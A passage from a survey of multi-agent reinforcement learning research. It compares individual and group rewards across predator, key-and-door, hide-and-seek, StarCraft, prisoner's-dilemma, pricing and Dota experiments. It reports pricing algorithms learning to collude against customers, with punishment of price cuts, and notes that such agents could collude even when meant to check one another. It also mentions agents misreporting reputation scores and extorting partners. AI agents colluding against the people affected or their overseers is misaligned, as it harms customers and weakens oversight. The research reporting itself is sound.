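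Selfish predators can work together because each benefits from the others' positions. Prey running from one predator may run towards another, so a predator can have a better chance of making the kill by cutting off an escape route than by joining the chase. Zhao and colleagues show one predator doing this. Each predator is only trying to get the prey for itself, even though the group looks as if it had assigned the roles of chaser and blocker. In the terms used for the July incident, the predators are using others' help without having to give anything up.

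Sharing rewards equally discouraged predators from hunting when each was penalized for its own movement. Suppose a kill is worth 1, and joining the chase raises the chance of a kill by 10 percentage points but carries a penalty of 0.03. The group gains 0.07. But if six predators share the reward equally, the one that joins gets only a sixth of 0.10, or about 0.017, which is less than its penalty. If the whole reward instead goes to the killer, joining is worthwhile when the predator makes more than 30% of the extra kills itself. In the experiment, even a small movement penalty made predators that shared equally almost stop moving. At a somewhat higher penalty they earned nothing, while predators rewarded only for their own kills still hunted well at the highest penalty tested.

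The predators shared the reward for a kill but not the penalty for effort, so their free-riding doesn't show that group reward in general makes agents lazy. If they had shared both, joining the chase would have raised the predator's reward by a sixth of 0.07, or about 0.012, and standing still would have been a mistake. A developer would create the same incentive to do nothing by rewarding language-model agents for their team's success but penalizing each one for its own computing time.

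Zhao and colleagues also trained predators that had already learned to hunt selfishly for another 60,000 episodes. When this second stage shared rewards equally, the number of kills fell significantly. They suggest that free-riding may be the cause, but kills also fell when moving carried no penalty and the predators had no reason to save effort. Difficulty with credit assignment more plausibly explains that case, since a predator that has wandered off receives the same reward as the one that made the kill.

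Zhao and colleagues conclude that sharing rewards is neither necessary nor sufficient for coordinated hunting. But in this game, what benefits a hunter usually benefits the group. The researchers doubt that selfish agents could manage most of the tasks on which people cooperate.

### A gift that the other agent cannot see

Malenfant and Richards's game with one key and two doors has the opposite structure. Once an agent has opened its own door, it gains nothing for itself by leaving the key for the other agent. An agent receives a reward of 0.5 for opening a door, and each agent receives a further 1 if both doors open. The agents move around a small grid for up to 150 steps and see only the squares next to them.

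Another experiment tested each reward alone. When agents were rewarded only for opening their own doors, they never succeeded together, and whichever reached the key first opened its door. With only the joint reward, they sometimes succeeded together, but much less often than with both rewards. Group reward was therefore necessary in this game, but individual reward helped too. Without individual reward, an agent earned nothing until the pair had found the key, opened a door, dropped the key, found it again and opened the other door. A reward for the first door probably helped agents learn the first half of this sequence.

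Individual reward alone gave no joint success, even though an agent loses almost nothing by leaving the key once its own door is open. But an agent that drops the key too early loses its reward, so training may have discouraged dropping the key in general, even when it would have done no harm.

With both rewards, agents trained with two of the algorithms learned to open their own doors but then almost always kept the key. Some of the worst results came from methods designed for credit assignment, which combine the agents' separate estimates of future reward into one estimate for the team. Agents trained with these methods even stopped opening their own doors. Malenfant and Richards think noise from the agent without a reward drowned out what the successful agent could have learned.

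The researchers tried several ways of making the problem easier. Telling each agent whether its door was open and whether it was holding the key did not help. Seeing their own last action helped plain policy-gradient agents, presumably because they could then connect the joint reward with having dropped the key, but PPO agents given the same information still failed. An extra reward of 1 for dropping the key after using it made agents succeed sooner, but a penalty for holding on to the key led them to avoid the key altogether.

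Even the successful agents learned unreliably, and the value of leaving the key keeps changing as the partner learns. Malenfant and Richards derived a correction for this. The version that worked best scales the part of the policy update that comes from the joint reward, according to how uncertain the agent's own policy is at the final step, and adds the result to the normal update. Over 26,000 episodes, agents reached fairly high rates of joint success with or without the correction, but the results varied much less with it.

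The correction doesn't require access to the other agent's policy, but the trainer must know which part of the reward is individual and which is joint. When Malenfant and Richards reversed the correction's sign, the agents competed for the key and joint success declined.

### Teams that learned from one shared reward

Despite these failures, group reward worked in other games with very little help in assigning credit. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of one to three agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with walls, boxes and ramps. At each step, every hider received 1 if no seeker saw any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. The hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move, and no agent received a reward for touching the objects.

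After about 25 million episodes, the hiders had learned to build shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. The seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away. Much later, the seekers learned to ride on top of a box to the shelter, so the hiders learned to lock all the boxes before building.

The hiders divided this work among themselves, often each fetching a different box. They learned to do this even though a hider that locked a box got the same reward as a teammate that did nothing. During the preparation time, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a hider working alone, and teams of three locked 36% more. These gains are modest for two or three times as many workers, but the number of boxes also limited how much a team could do.

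Baker and colleagues trained the agents with PPO and a network that saw the whole game and estimated future reward. The agents shared weights, but agents with separate weights went through the same stages after more training. The scale of the training probably mattered more. The agents took 132 million episodes to reach the stage at which hiders defended against ramps, and they never reached it when Baker and colleagues cut the experience used in each update to a quarter or less of the normal amount. Perhaps a large enough sample averages out the noise that teammates add to a shared reward.

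Group reward also worked in StarCraft, a video game about battles between two armies. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) used 16 battle scenarios in which each agent controls one unit and all the agents on a side receive the same team reward. The agents learn with a method called independent PPO. They share weights, but each agent estimates its future reward from its own observations and treats its teammates as part of the environment, so the algorithm doesn't calculate how much each agent contributed.

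The table below shows a comparison with MAPPO, a version of PPO in which the network that estimates future reward receives information about the whole battlefield during training. The MAPPO figures come from another group's experiments, so differences in implementation may explain some of the gap.

| Scenario | Independent PPO, battles won | MAPPO, battles won |
|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 80% | 0% |
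| Six units against eight | 60% | 9% |
| Eight units against nine | 90% | 80% |
| Three units against three | 100% | 99.9% |

*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) reports that PPO was competitive with other methods in four kinds of cooperative game, including StarCraft, simulated football and the card game Hanabi. PPO needed little tuning, but settings that suited a single agent often worked badly for a team.

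Schroeder de Witt and colleagues think their StarCraft scenarios lack a difficulty that would make simple methods fail. Suppose two agents each gain 10 if both attack, lose 10 if only one does, and get nothing if neither does. If the partner attacks with probability q, attacking brings 10q − 10(1 − q) on average, which is positive only when q is above one half. So while both agents mostly hold back, each learns to hold back even more, although attacking together is best for both. In a battle that lasts many steps, the agents can reach a joint manoeuvre through small adjustments that each improve the result a little. Independent PPO did run into the difficulty of learning to attack together in a separate test designed to produce it.

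Agents in the key game can't learn through such a series of small improvements, because a key is worth nothing unless the partner uses it. Independent PPO, which did well in StarCraft, failed in the key game. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues found that PPO's limit on the size of updates was essential to its success in StarCraft. Malenfant and Richards suspect that the same limit may have prevented PPO agents from learning to leave the key.

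### Which games needed group reward

| Game | Does cooperating pay the agent that does it? | Result with individual reward | Result with group reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfpack | Yes, through a bonus for hunting together | Joint hunting when the bonus was large | Not tested |
| Predators and prey | Often, since other predators block the prey's escape | The most kills | Fewer kills, and almost no movement when effort had a cost |
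| Shared apples | Rarely, because others eat what one agent leaves | Overharvesting, or recovery by shooting rivals | Stable harvesting with scores learned from group results |
| One key, two doors | No | No joint success | Some joint success, and more when individual reward was added |
| Hide-and-seek | Not measured | Not tested | Division of labour |
| StarCraft battles | Not measured | Not tested | High win rates |

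Agents learned to cooperate without group reward when cooperating raised their own chances of success, as it did for the wolves and the predators. When the benefit went mainly to others, agents trained on individual reward did not cooperate, even with the key, which they could give away at almost no loss to themselves. The river-cleaning game of Willis and colleagues fits this pattern, since cleaning the river feeds everyone except the agent that spends its time cleaning. Hide-and-seek and StarCraft show only that group reward can be enough. Hiders rewarded individually for staying out of sight might also have learned to build shelters.

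Group reward seems to have worked better when training could more easily connect an action with the group's result. In hide-and-seek, agents received a new reward at every step after the preparation time, and Baker and colleagues trained them on enormous amounts of experience. In the key game, agents received the joint reward only once, at the end, and only if a partner that didn't know about the gift used it.

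This fits the theoretical prediction that, when agents repair the same code, individual reward can teach an agent to read a colleague's notes but not to write any. The key game suggests that even rewarding an agent partly for its colleagues' results might not teach it to write notes, unless the training also shows that somebody has used them.

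## Cooperation learned from individual reward

In the game with one key and two doors, an agent that left the key could get nothing in return. When agents meet repeatedly and react to one another, an agent that cooperates may benefit later, and cooperation can be stable under individual reward if agents give enough weight to later rounds. Even then, agents that learn independently in the repeated prisoner's dilemma usually learn to defect. Researchers have found several ways to train agents to cooperate while keeping each agent's reward purely individual.

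### Learning to adapt to different partners

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In their version, a player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2. Two cooperators therefore get 1 point each per round, and two defectors get 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

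An agent gains from cooperating only if doing so makes its partner more likely to cooperate in the next round. Since the partner's cooperation is worth 2, the probability of it must rise by more than 50 percentage points, ignoring discounting. Untrained agents act more or less at random and barely react to each other, so each learns to defect, and after that neither ever sees its partner return cooperation.

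Weis and colleagues changed the agents' opponents so that each learning agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a simple program that never learned. Each program had five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers chose these probabilities at random, so some programs rewarded cooperation and others hardly reacted to it. An agent had to use the moves so far to work out what kind of partner it had.

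With this mix, the learning agents came to cooperate with each other under both algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. One is advantage actor-critic (A2C), a standard policy-gradient method. The other trains a network to predict how a game will continue and then favours moves that bring more reward in simulated continuations of 15 rounds. Weis and colleagues plot the cooperation rates, averaged over ten training runs, but don't state final percentages.

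When the researchers removed the random programs, agents trained with either algorithm ended up defecting. For the predicting algorithm, they also removed the programs' games from the network's initial training data, so the starting policy changed too. Agents also ended up defecting when the programs stayed but each agent knew from the start what kind of partner it faced. An agent with that information can follow a separate, fixed rule for other learners. It doesn't need to learn during the game how its partner responds, so its partner has little chance to influence it.

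To see why the mix works, Weis and colleagues first trained an agent against random programs only. It learned to identify its partner's habits and settle on the best response within a game. They then froze this agent's weights and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to exploit the first one's readiness to adapt by using extortion, a strategy that makes cooperation worthwhile for the partner while keeping most of the gain.

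For example, an extorting agent might cooperate 80% of the time after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. Each time the partner cooperates, it gives up 1 and gets back 0.8 × 2, or 1.6, in the next round. The partner's best response is to always cooperate, which earns it 0.6 per round and the extorting agent 1.2. If the extorting agent returned cooperation only slightly more than half the time, it could earn nearly 1.5 and leave its partner almost nothing. In the experiment, the new agent earned about 1.25 per round with A2C and about 0.9 with the predicting algorithm.

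Weis and colleagues then let two extorting agents train against each other. If both follow the 80% rule, each can now gain by cooperating more, because holding back gains it 1 but loses it 1.6 in the next round. The more reliably one agent returns cooperation, the more the other gains by doing the same. In the experiment, cooperation rose within each game as the agents adapted to each other, and training then reinforced it from game to game. In the mixed training, these steps happen together. The random programs keep the agents adaptable, and each agent learns to use the other's adaptability.

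The process can also reverse. In the example, if both agents returned cooperation less than half the time, each would do better by defecting. Pairs of extorting A2C agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some later fell back into mutual defection, depending on the random seed. A fixed game length can also undermine cooperation, because agents have reason to defect in a known last round, then in the one before it, and so on. Weis and colleagues argue that 100 rounds are enough for their small networks to behave as if the game had no end, but more capable agents might not.

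### Earlier methods that anticipate a partner's learning

Earlier researchers built the influence on a partner's learning into the algorithm itself. An ordinary learner treats its partner as a fixed part of the environment. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method called LOLA, in which an agent takes into account what its partner is about to learn. If θ¹ and θ² are the two agents' weights and V¹ and V² their expected rewards, an ordinary learner adjusts θ¹ to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²). A LOLA agent instead adjusts it to increase

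V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), where Δθ² = η ∇V²(θ¹, θ²)

Here ∇V² is the direction in which the partner would change its weights to earn more, and η is the size of its step. The step depends on the first agent's weights, θ¹, because the first agent's behaviour affects which changes would earn the partner more. A LOLA agent can therefore move towards a policy that makes cooperating the partner's best next step.

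Foerster and colleagues used a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation gives each player −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2. Pairs of ordinary learners averaged −1.98, while pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and mostly learned tit-for-tat. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, the LOLA pairs still averaged −1.17. A LOLA agent paired with an ordinary learner got −1.28 and its partner got −1.54, so even a developer who cared only about its own agent's reward would have reason to switch to LOLA.

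LOLA worked less well when agents could not read their partner's weights. In the Coin Game, a red and a blue agent each gain 1 point for picking up any coin, but when one takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins of either colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents picked up were their own colour, but this fell to about 60% when they had to infer their partner's policy from its behaviour.

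LOLA's assumptions are also inconsistent when two LOLA agents meet, because each assumes that the other is an ordinary learner. *COLA* (2022) calls the resulting behaviour "arrogant", since each agent expects to shape the other without adapting in turn, and proposes a version with consistent assumptions. *LOQA* (2024) summarizes another successor, which blends LOLA with a more stable learning rule.

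*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) removed the need to see the partner's weights. Its agents could look back over enough successive games to observe an ordinary learner change its behaviour. The agents learned to extort ordinary learners and, in a group that contained both kinds, to cooperate with one another. When the researchers removed the ordinary learners, the remaining agents defected. The 2026 experiment replaces the ordinary learners with fixed random programs. This simplification works because an agent that adapts during a game can itself be the learner that others try to influence.

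Meulemans and colleagues also explain why LOLA works. A LOLA agent that looks only a few learning steps ahead anticipates a partner similar to its real one, which is hard to extort. When both agents look many steps ahead, they expect much more pliable partners, so they try to extort each other and earn little.

The method depends on giving each action the right credit for its influence on a partner's learning. If a partner learns from a batch of 100 games, one action in one game has only a tiny effect on what it learns, but that effect carries over into all the games that follow. The algorithm adds up these tiny effects. Whole groups ended up defecting under an earlier method and a simplified version of this one, both of which put too much weight on the current game.

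In a two-player version of the river-cleaning game, Meulemans and colleagues' agents, trained in the mixed group, earned more than agents trained with earlier methods, shared the cleaning more evenly and attacked each other less. Willis and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate in their river game only when they shared rewards. Their failure to cooperate with individual rewards may therefore reflect how they learned as well as whose rewards they learned from, although cooperation is also easier to sustain when only one other player could shirk. Meulemans and colleagues' agents left more of the cleaning to their partners when those partners were ordinary learners.

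### Reputation in larger groups

In a larger population, the agent that receives help may not meet the helper again for a long time, but others can still repay the helper if they hear what it did. In *Learning to Cooperate with Emergent Reputation via Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) presented COOPER, a method in which agents learn how to judge one another while learning how to act. They tested it mainly in a donation game, where an agent can give up 0.3 so that its partner gains 0.5.

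Ten agents play for 50 rounds in random pairs. Each agent keeps a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent and shares its scores with its neighbours in a network. One part of the agent combines the neighbours' scores with its own, another adjusts a partner's score after the agent plays with that partner, and a third, the policy, uses the scores to decide whether to donate. All three parts learn from the agent's own reward, and the setup doesn't define whether a high score means a good partner.

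In a network where a few agents have many connections, the COOPER agents cooperated about 73% of the time. Ordinary PPO agents learned to defect in a fully connected group, even when donating cost only 0.1. The COOPER agents cooperated much less without their neighbours' scores, and they did not learn to cooperate at all without direct experience, because the gossip then had no connection with what anyone had done.

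The result was sensitive to several changes in the setup:

| Setup | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 10 agents, honest gossip, all scores start at 0 | 72.6% |
| 30 agents | 39.8% |
| 60 agents | 33.6% |
| 10 agents that can misreport scores | 47% |
| 10 agents, random starting scores | 48% |
| 10 agents, all scores start at 1 | 38% |

Song and colleagues suspect that cooperation fell in larger groups because gossip took longer to spread. They gave every group the same number of training steps, so larger groups might have done better with more training. The drop still matters for a population as large as the one in July, especially because agents there could change their names.

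In fully connected groups, the agents learned a strange convention in which cooperating lowered a partner's score and defecting raised it, so two agents would both cooperate in one round and both defect in the next. Song and colleagues consider this stable because an agent gains nothing by breaking the pattern. In their example, an agent earns 0.2 and then 0 by following the convention, or earns 0.5 and then loses 0.3 by defecting first. The totals are equal, but if agents discount later rewards at all, defecting first comes out slightly ahead, so the convention gives them very little reason to keep cooperating.

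A single COOPER agent could also change the behaviour of a group. Song and colleagues placed one among nine programs that defected by default but cooperated with any agent whose score was high enough. Through individual reward, the COOPER agent learned to cooperate consistently, and the programs cooperated with it in return. It then gave them better scores, and they began to cooperate with one another. In a more varied group, the COOPER agent cooperated slightly less with programs that cooperated unconditionally, since they would cooperate anyway. It did not exploit them fully because doing so would have hurt its reputation.

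### Cooperation at the expense of outsiders

Agents that sell competing products can cooperate by keeping their prices high. They all profit, but their customers pay more. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) simulated a market in which each seller set its prices with Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm that keeps an estimate of the long-run reward of each action in each situation. Each algorithm's only reward was its own firm's profit, and the algorithms could communicate only through the prices they set.

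With two sellers, the algorithms typically learned to capture between 70% and 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would earn over normal competition. Calvano and colleagues then forced one algorithm to cut its price, to test whether the two were colluding or had merely failed to learn to compete. The other algorithm cut its own price in response, which made the first cut unprofitable, and both returned to high prices over the following rounds. The algorithms had learned this pattern of punishment and forgiveness without being programmed to follow it.

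Prices remained above the competitive level with three or four sellers, although the effect was smaller. The algorithms also needed hundreds of thousands of pricing rounds to settle, in a market much simpler and more stable than most real ones. But the experiment shows that individual reward can produce cooperation that the people affected would rather prevent. A developer that wants its agents to compete, or to check one another's work, cannot rely on separate rewards to keep them from colluding.

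### How exploration can undo cooperation

Punishing and forgiving work only if agents can recognize a pattern in what others do. But agents also explore during training, sometimes trying actions that do not currently look best. Weng and Lee (2026), in *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied how this exploration affected 900 agents arranged in a grid, each playing the prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. All the agents used the same network weights, but each agent's reward was its own average payoff.

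The agents chose each action with a probability proportional to exp(Q/τ), where Q is the action's estimated long-run reward and τ is the temperature. If Q is 0.1 higher for cooperating than for defecting, an agent is about 2.7 times as likely to cooperate as to defect at a temperature of 0.1, but only about 1.1 times as likely at a temperature of 1. Weng and Lee lowered the temperature gradually during training and compared schedules with different amounts of early exploration.

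Agents that explored little cooperated at a high rate even when defecting was fairly tempting. Cooperation declined steadily as exploration increased, and fastest when the temptation to defect was strong. Weng and Lee measured cooperation after training, at the same low temperature for every population, so the direct effect of random moves doesn't fully explain the decline. Agents that explored more had learned nearly the same estimates for cooperating and defecting. The result held on average over 30 training runs and in populations of up to 2,500 agents.

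Weng and Lee think the shared network could not learn well from the experience of so many agents in different and changing circumstances. Each agent saw only its own last move and its neighbours' last moves, and the same moves can mean different things at different stages of training. When the researchers also gave the network the current temperature and a measure of training progress, cooperation no longer fell as exploration increased. Adding only one of these signals helped at some levels of exploration but not at others.

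Another possible cause is that exploration makes copies act less alike. With little randomness, neighbours that see similar moves make the same choice, so cooperators tend to have cooperative neighbours and cooperating looks rewarding. More random choices weaken this correlation. Another of Weng and Lee's results fits this explanation. They divided the agents at random into ten groups with separate networks, so only about one neighbour in ten still used the same network. Cooperation became less sensitive to exploration, but it was much lower to begin with. However, the experiment was not designed to separate the two explanations.

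Developers cannot simply do without exploration, but randomness does not always prevent cooperation. In Weis and colleagues' experiment, programs with randomly chosen rules made cooperation possible. Each program kept the same rule for a whole game, so agents that remembered all the previous moves could learn it. Weng and Lee's agents, by contrast, could use only the last move, and their neighbours' habits kept changing.

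### What agents trained alone would lack

These experiments show that agents can learn to cooperate without group reward, at least when they interact repeatedly. They do not show that agents trained alone would cooperate, because all the agents learned among other players. The LOLA agents had partners whose learning they could influence, and the pricing algorithms had rivals that undercut them. An agent that repairs code by itself, with a reward for passing the tests, has no other players to return its favours or punish it for refusing to help.

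The closest case to training alone is the agent that Weis and colleagues first trained against random programs. It had never played with another learning agent, yet a new partner could get it to cooperate because it had learned to adapt. But it had practised the same game with other players, which sometimes rewarded cooperation. An agent that has learned to adapt only to error messages may or may not respond to a partner in the same way.

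Weis and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to large language models, which also adapt to what they read during a task and have learned from very varied data. Their own agents were far simpler networks that chose between only two moves and had not learned from human text.

Even if the findings carry over, they explain only help that eventually benefits the helper. In all these games, a cooperating agent gives up some reward now and earns more later, so cooperating increases its total reward over the episode. The findings don't explain why an agent would end its own run to test an idea for others, because that agent could not benefit afterward, even from a good reputation.

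## Experiments on when group reward enters training

A developer can use group reward at the start, middle, or end of training. If agents trained alone already have most of the skills they need, a short final stage of group reward might be enough for them to cooperate. Agents that learn to cooperate earlier in training might also keep doing so after the developer goes back to individual reward. Most of the experiments below date from 2018 to 2021, before the current language-model agents, and used networks that learned one game from scratch.

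### Solo practice before joint training

In *CM3*, Yang, Nakhaei and colleagues (2018) divided training into two stages. In the first, an agent trains alone to reach any of several goals. In the second, several copies of that agent act together, each with its own goal, and training maximizes the sum of their rewards. The copies keep the weights from the first stage and gain an extra part of the network that processes what they see of one another. The first-stage network had no input about other agents, so the copies must have learned any response to one another in the second stage.

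The solo stage exists because agents that cannot yet reach their own goals rarely get into situations where cooperation would help. If two untrained cars each reach a narrow merge in one episode out of 20, they meet there in about one episode out of 400, so they get almost no practice at letting each other through. If solo training raises each car's rate to 90%, they meet in 81% of episodes.

Yang and colleagues tested agents on three kinds of task. In the first, agents had to reach assigned targets without colliding. In the second, cars in a traffic simulator had to cross into each other's lanes. The third was a grid game called Checkers, in which one agent gains 1 point for a red square and loses half a point for a yellow one, and the other agent has the opposite preferences. Squares disappear when an agent collects them, and the highest total requires each agent to clear a path for the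 other.

To measure what solo practice contributed, the researchers also trained the full second-stage network from the start, with all agents present and the same summed reward. These agents learned more slowly and less stably in every task. The researchers then compared CM3 with three methods that had no solo stage: independent learners, each with its own reward, and two earlier methods, COMA and QMIX, that learn from the total reward.

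| Task | CM3 | Own reward, no solo stage | Total reward, no solo stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching targets | Solved | Equally good in the end, but over 15,000 episodes later | Settled on worse behaviour |
| Changing lanes | Solved | Drove straight on without merging | QMIX about as good as CM3; COMA drove straight on |
| Checkers | Reached the best possible total | Did worst | About 10,000 episodes slower |

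Individual reward was enough for reaching targets, where an agent that avoided collisions also avoided a penalty. The independent learners failed at the other two tasks, but the reason is less clear because they had no solo stage and also lacked the information about the whole game that the other methods used in training. None of the methods combined solo practice with later individual reward in a group, so the experiments don't show whether skilled agents still needed group reward.

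COMA's failure to change lanes shows that the total reward was not sufficient either. Yang and colleagues think the main difficulty there was credit assignment. Ordinary group reward multiplies each agent's action by everyone's combined result, whereas CM3 estimates separately how agent m's action affected agent n's goal:

credit = Qₙ(s, a) − Σ πₘ(â) × Qₙ(s, â)

The first term is agent n's expected future reward, given the situation s and everything the agents just did. The second is the average of that expected reward over all the actions â that m might have taken, weighted by how likely m was to take each. If a car's expected reward is 0.9 after its neighbour brakes, but 0.6 on average over everything the neighbour might have done, the braking gets a credit of 0.3. Agents trained without this separate estimate learned to reach their own goals quickly, but collided often and could not maintain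 a cooperative solution.

This may be why group reward worked as a second stage here but harmed Zhao and colleagues' predators, which already coordinated well when they began to share rewards equally.

### Ball skills before team play

A later DeepMind project took solo practice much further. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021) trained simulated players that each have 56 controllable joints and must learn to stand up before they can learn to play.

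The players first learned human-like movement by imitating recordings of people playing football, which totalled an hour and 45 minutes. Each player then practised four drills alone: following a moving target, dribbling, shooting, and kicking the ball to a fixed target within a few seconds. Finally, they played two-against-two matches. Both players on a team were copies of the same policy and received the same reward for a goal, but each chose its actions from its own view of the pitch, without being told what its teammate would do.

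During the matches, training penalized players for moving too differently from how they had moved in the drills. The penalty was small as long as a player's behaviour resembled its behaviour in any one of the four drills, so it could switch from dribbling to shooting as the game required. This helped players score their first goals sooner, since random movement rarely produces a goal.

In the drills, the players practised kicking to a target, which is almost all the skill a pass requires. But no drill included a teammate, so they had no reason to pass. Passing, moving into open space and taking up defensive positions appeared only in the matches, after an early period in which the players mostly played for themselves.

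The team shared the reward for a goal, which matters because it can make passing worthwhile. Suppose a goal is worth 1, a player has a 20% chance of scoring, and a teammate would have a 35% chance after a pass. Passing lowers the first player's expected reward by 0.20 if only the scorer is rewarded, but raises it by 0.15 if the team shares the reward. However, Liu and colleagues also used extra rewards to guide learning during the matches, so the shared reward for goals was not the only influence on what the players learned.

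The researchers measured coordination with techniques from earlier AI research and from the statistical analysis of human football. Teams that performed better tended to move better and coordinate more, and their players were better at predicting what teammates and opponents would do. This correlation suggests that winning depended on more than good individual movement, but it doesn't establish which reward produced the coordination.

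### Raising the shared part of the reward gradually

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's system for Dota 2, had no solo stage. Five copies of one policy controlled the five heroes on a team and played together throughout training, but how much of the reward they shared changed. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls the weight on the team's average reward, t in the earlier formula, "team spirit". It rose from 0.3 to 1 over the ten months before the system beat the world champions in April 2019. In a second training run, it started at 0.3 and began rising to 0.8 after 13 days. OpenAI had planned to raise it to 1 again, but the second run matched the first system's skill before that point.

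OpenAI wanted fully shared reward in the end, because the aim was for the team to win. It started with little sharing because shared rewards make it harder to learn which of a hero's own actions were good. The last column of the table estimates how many episodes a hero needs to detect how an action affects its own result, compared with a hero that shares nothing. The estimate assumes that the five heroes' results vary equally and independently.

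| Team spirit | Weight on own result | Weight on each teammate's result | Episodes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 0.06 | 1.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 5 |

Sharing reward at a level of 0.3 makes learning to fight barely harder, but gives agents little reason to help teammates. In the earlier worked example, helping one teammate was worthwhile only if that teammate's result counted for more than an eighth as much as the helper's own. The teammate's result counts for about a thirteenth as much at 0.3, and almost half as much at 0.8.

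OpenAI tested several fixed values of team spirit early in training. Agents with a value of 0 learned fastest at first, but those with 0.3 and 0.5 soon overtook them. By the time the agents played clearly better than a simple hand-written program, 0.5 was the fastest. OpenAI expected 1 to be best later on, but the test did not run long enough to find out.

Even with team spirit set to 0, heroes shared some rewards. Each hero earned its own reward for actions such as collecting gold, but every hero on the team received the reward for winning the game or destroying an enemy building. The experiment therefore supports increasing sharing gradually, but it doesn't show that the heroes could have learned teamwork from individual reward alone.

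By contrast, a smaller experiment rewarded agents only for winning or losing. They needed far more training than agents with the detailed rewards, but they still learned to beat the hand-written program consistently. They played the opening poorly and coordinated better in fights towards the end of the game. Group reward could thus teach teamwork from the start, without any reward for individual skill.

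The order of training also seems to have affected how the agents coped with the Divine Rapier, a powerful weapon that a hero drops on dying and anyone can pick up. In the first run, OpenAI added the item after team spirit had reached 1, and it caused no trouble. In the second run, the item was available from the start, and the agents' skill fell once they began to use it. OpenAI suspects that the item made rewards too variable for the agents to learn from, and that this mattered less once the team shared all rewards, but OpenAI did not test this explanation.

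### Taking the shared reward away

OpenAI also briefly tried setting the team spirit at random for each game and telling the agents its value, hoping they would explore both selfish and selfless play. It dropped the idea because it didn't seem to help. A year later, Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, got a similar idea to work by leaving agents unsure how much reward they shared.

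At the start of each episode, Baker randomly divided the agents into groups, some with only one member. Each agent's reward was a random mix of its own result and the results of the others in its group. Each agent received only a noisy report of who shared rewards with whom, and a measure of how noisy it was. After training, Baker tested the agents with purely individual rewards and told them so. The agents had experienced both individual and shared rewards in training, so the test was not entirely new to them.

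The main test was a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 2 and raises the other player's by 4. With two agents, about half the training episodes had purely individual rewards. In the other half, each agent's reward combined both payoffs using random weights. Cooperating immediately raised an agent's reward if its partner's payoff counted for more than half as much as its own, which happened three times out of four. An agent therefore had a direct reason to cooperate in about three episodes out of eight. In the rest, cooperating could raise its reward only by influencing what its partner did next.

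Agents trained on individual reward alone learned to defect. Agents trained with the random reward mixtures cooperated with each other in the test, when they no longer shared rewards. Their cooperation depended on the other player's behaviour, since they defected more against a program that always defected than against one that always cooperated. When three agents took turns playing, they could also decide how to treat a stranger from how they had seen it treat another agent.

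Uncertainty about which partners shared their reward was important in getting agents to reciprocate. When agents in the same group shared almost equally and always knew who was in their group, they never learned to return cooperation. They could follow one rule with partners who shared their reward and another with partners who did not, without watching what either did. Knowing the partner's type had the same effect in Weis and colleagues' experiment. Agents in Baker's experiment also ended up defecting when both received identical noisy reports. The reports had to differ so that one agent could learn something new from the other's behaviour.

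Training with group reward is therefore not enough to make agents cooperate when they know they are being rewarded individually. An agent that can reliably tell shared rewards from individual ones can learn to help when the reward is shared and not otherwise. The LessWrong explanation for the July sacrifices works only if the agents carried a habit learned under shared rewards into a test with separate scores. This is more likely if their training left them unsure which scores counted, or never included a situation where helping was clearly a mistake.

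Baker found the same advantage in games where agents had to choose their allies. In one, five agents each picked a partner. Agents that picked each other gained 2 points each, and an agent whose choice was not returned lost 2. Agents trained on individual reward formed no teams and earned nothing, but those trained with random sharing formed pairs that mostly stayed together for the whole episode. In another game, three agents competed for food that could support only two. After training with random sharing, a single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, because the other two worked together to keep it away from the food. Agents with fixed teams controlled the food more reliably than agents that had to find their own allies.

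These results show that cooperation lasted through a test, but Baker does not report whether it survived further training on individual reward alone. The theory of repeated games gives some reason to expect that it would in the prisoner's dilemma. With these payoffs, cooperation can be stable if another round is at least 50% likely, and in training it was 90% likely. Individual reward can therefore sustain this cooperation even if it could not produce it. It would not sustain a habit of making sacrifices that nobody repays, so further training on individual reward should gradually remove that habit.

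### New partners in new places

Agents that learn to cooperate with copies of themselves can develop habits that only those copies share. For example, two agents might have to step onto different squares, one above them and one below. If one always goes up and the other always goes down, they always succeed together, but either may fail with a partner that learned the reverse.

The usual solution is to train with many different partners. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) instead kept the same partner and varied the surroundings. Their agents learned to play Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare and deliver dishes together for one shared reward. Throughout training, a program generated new, workable kitchens from more than 10¹⁷ possible layouts.

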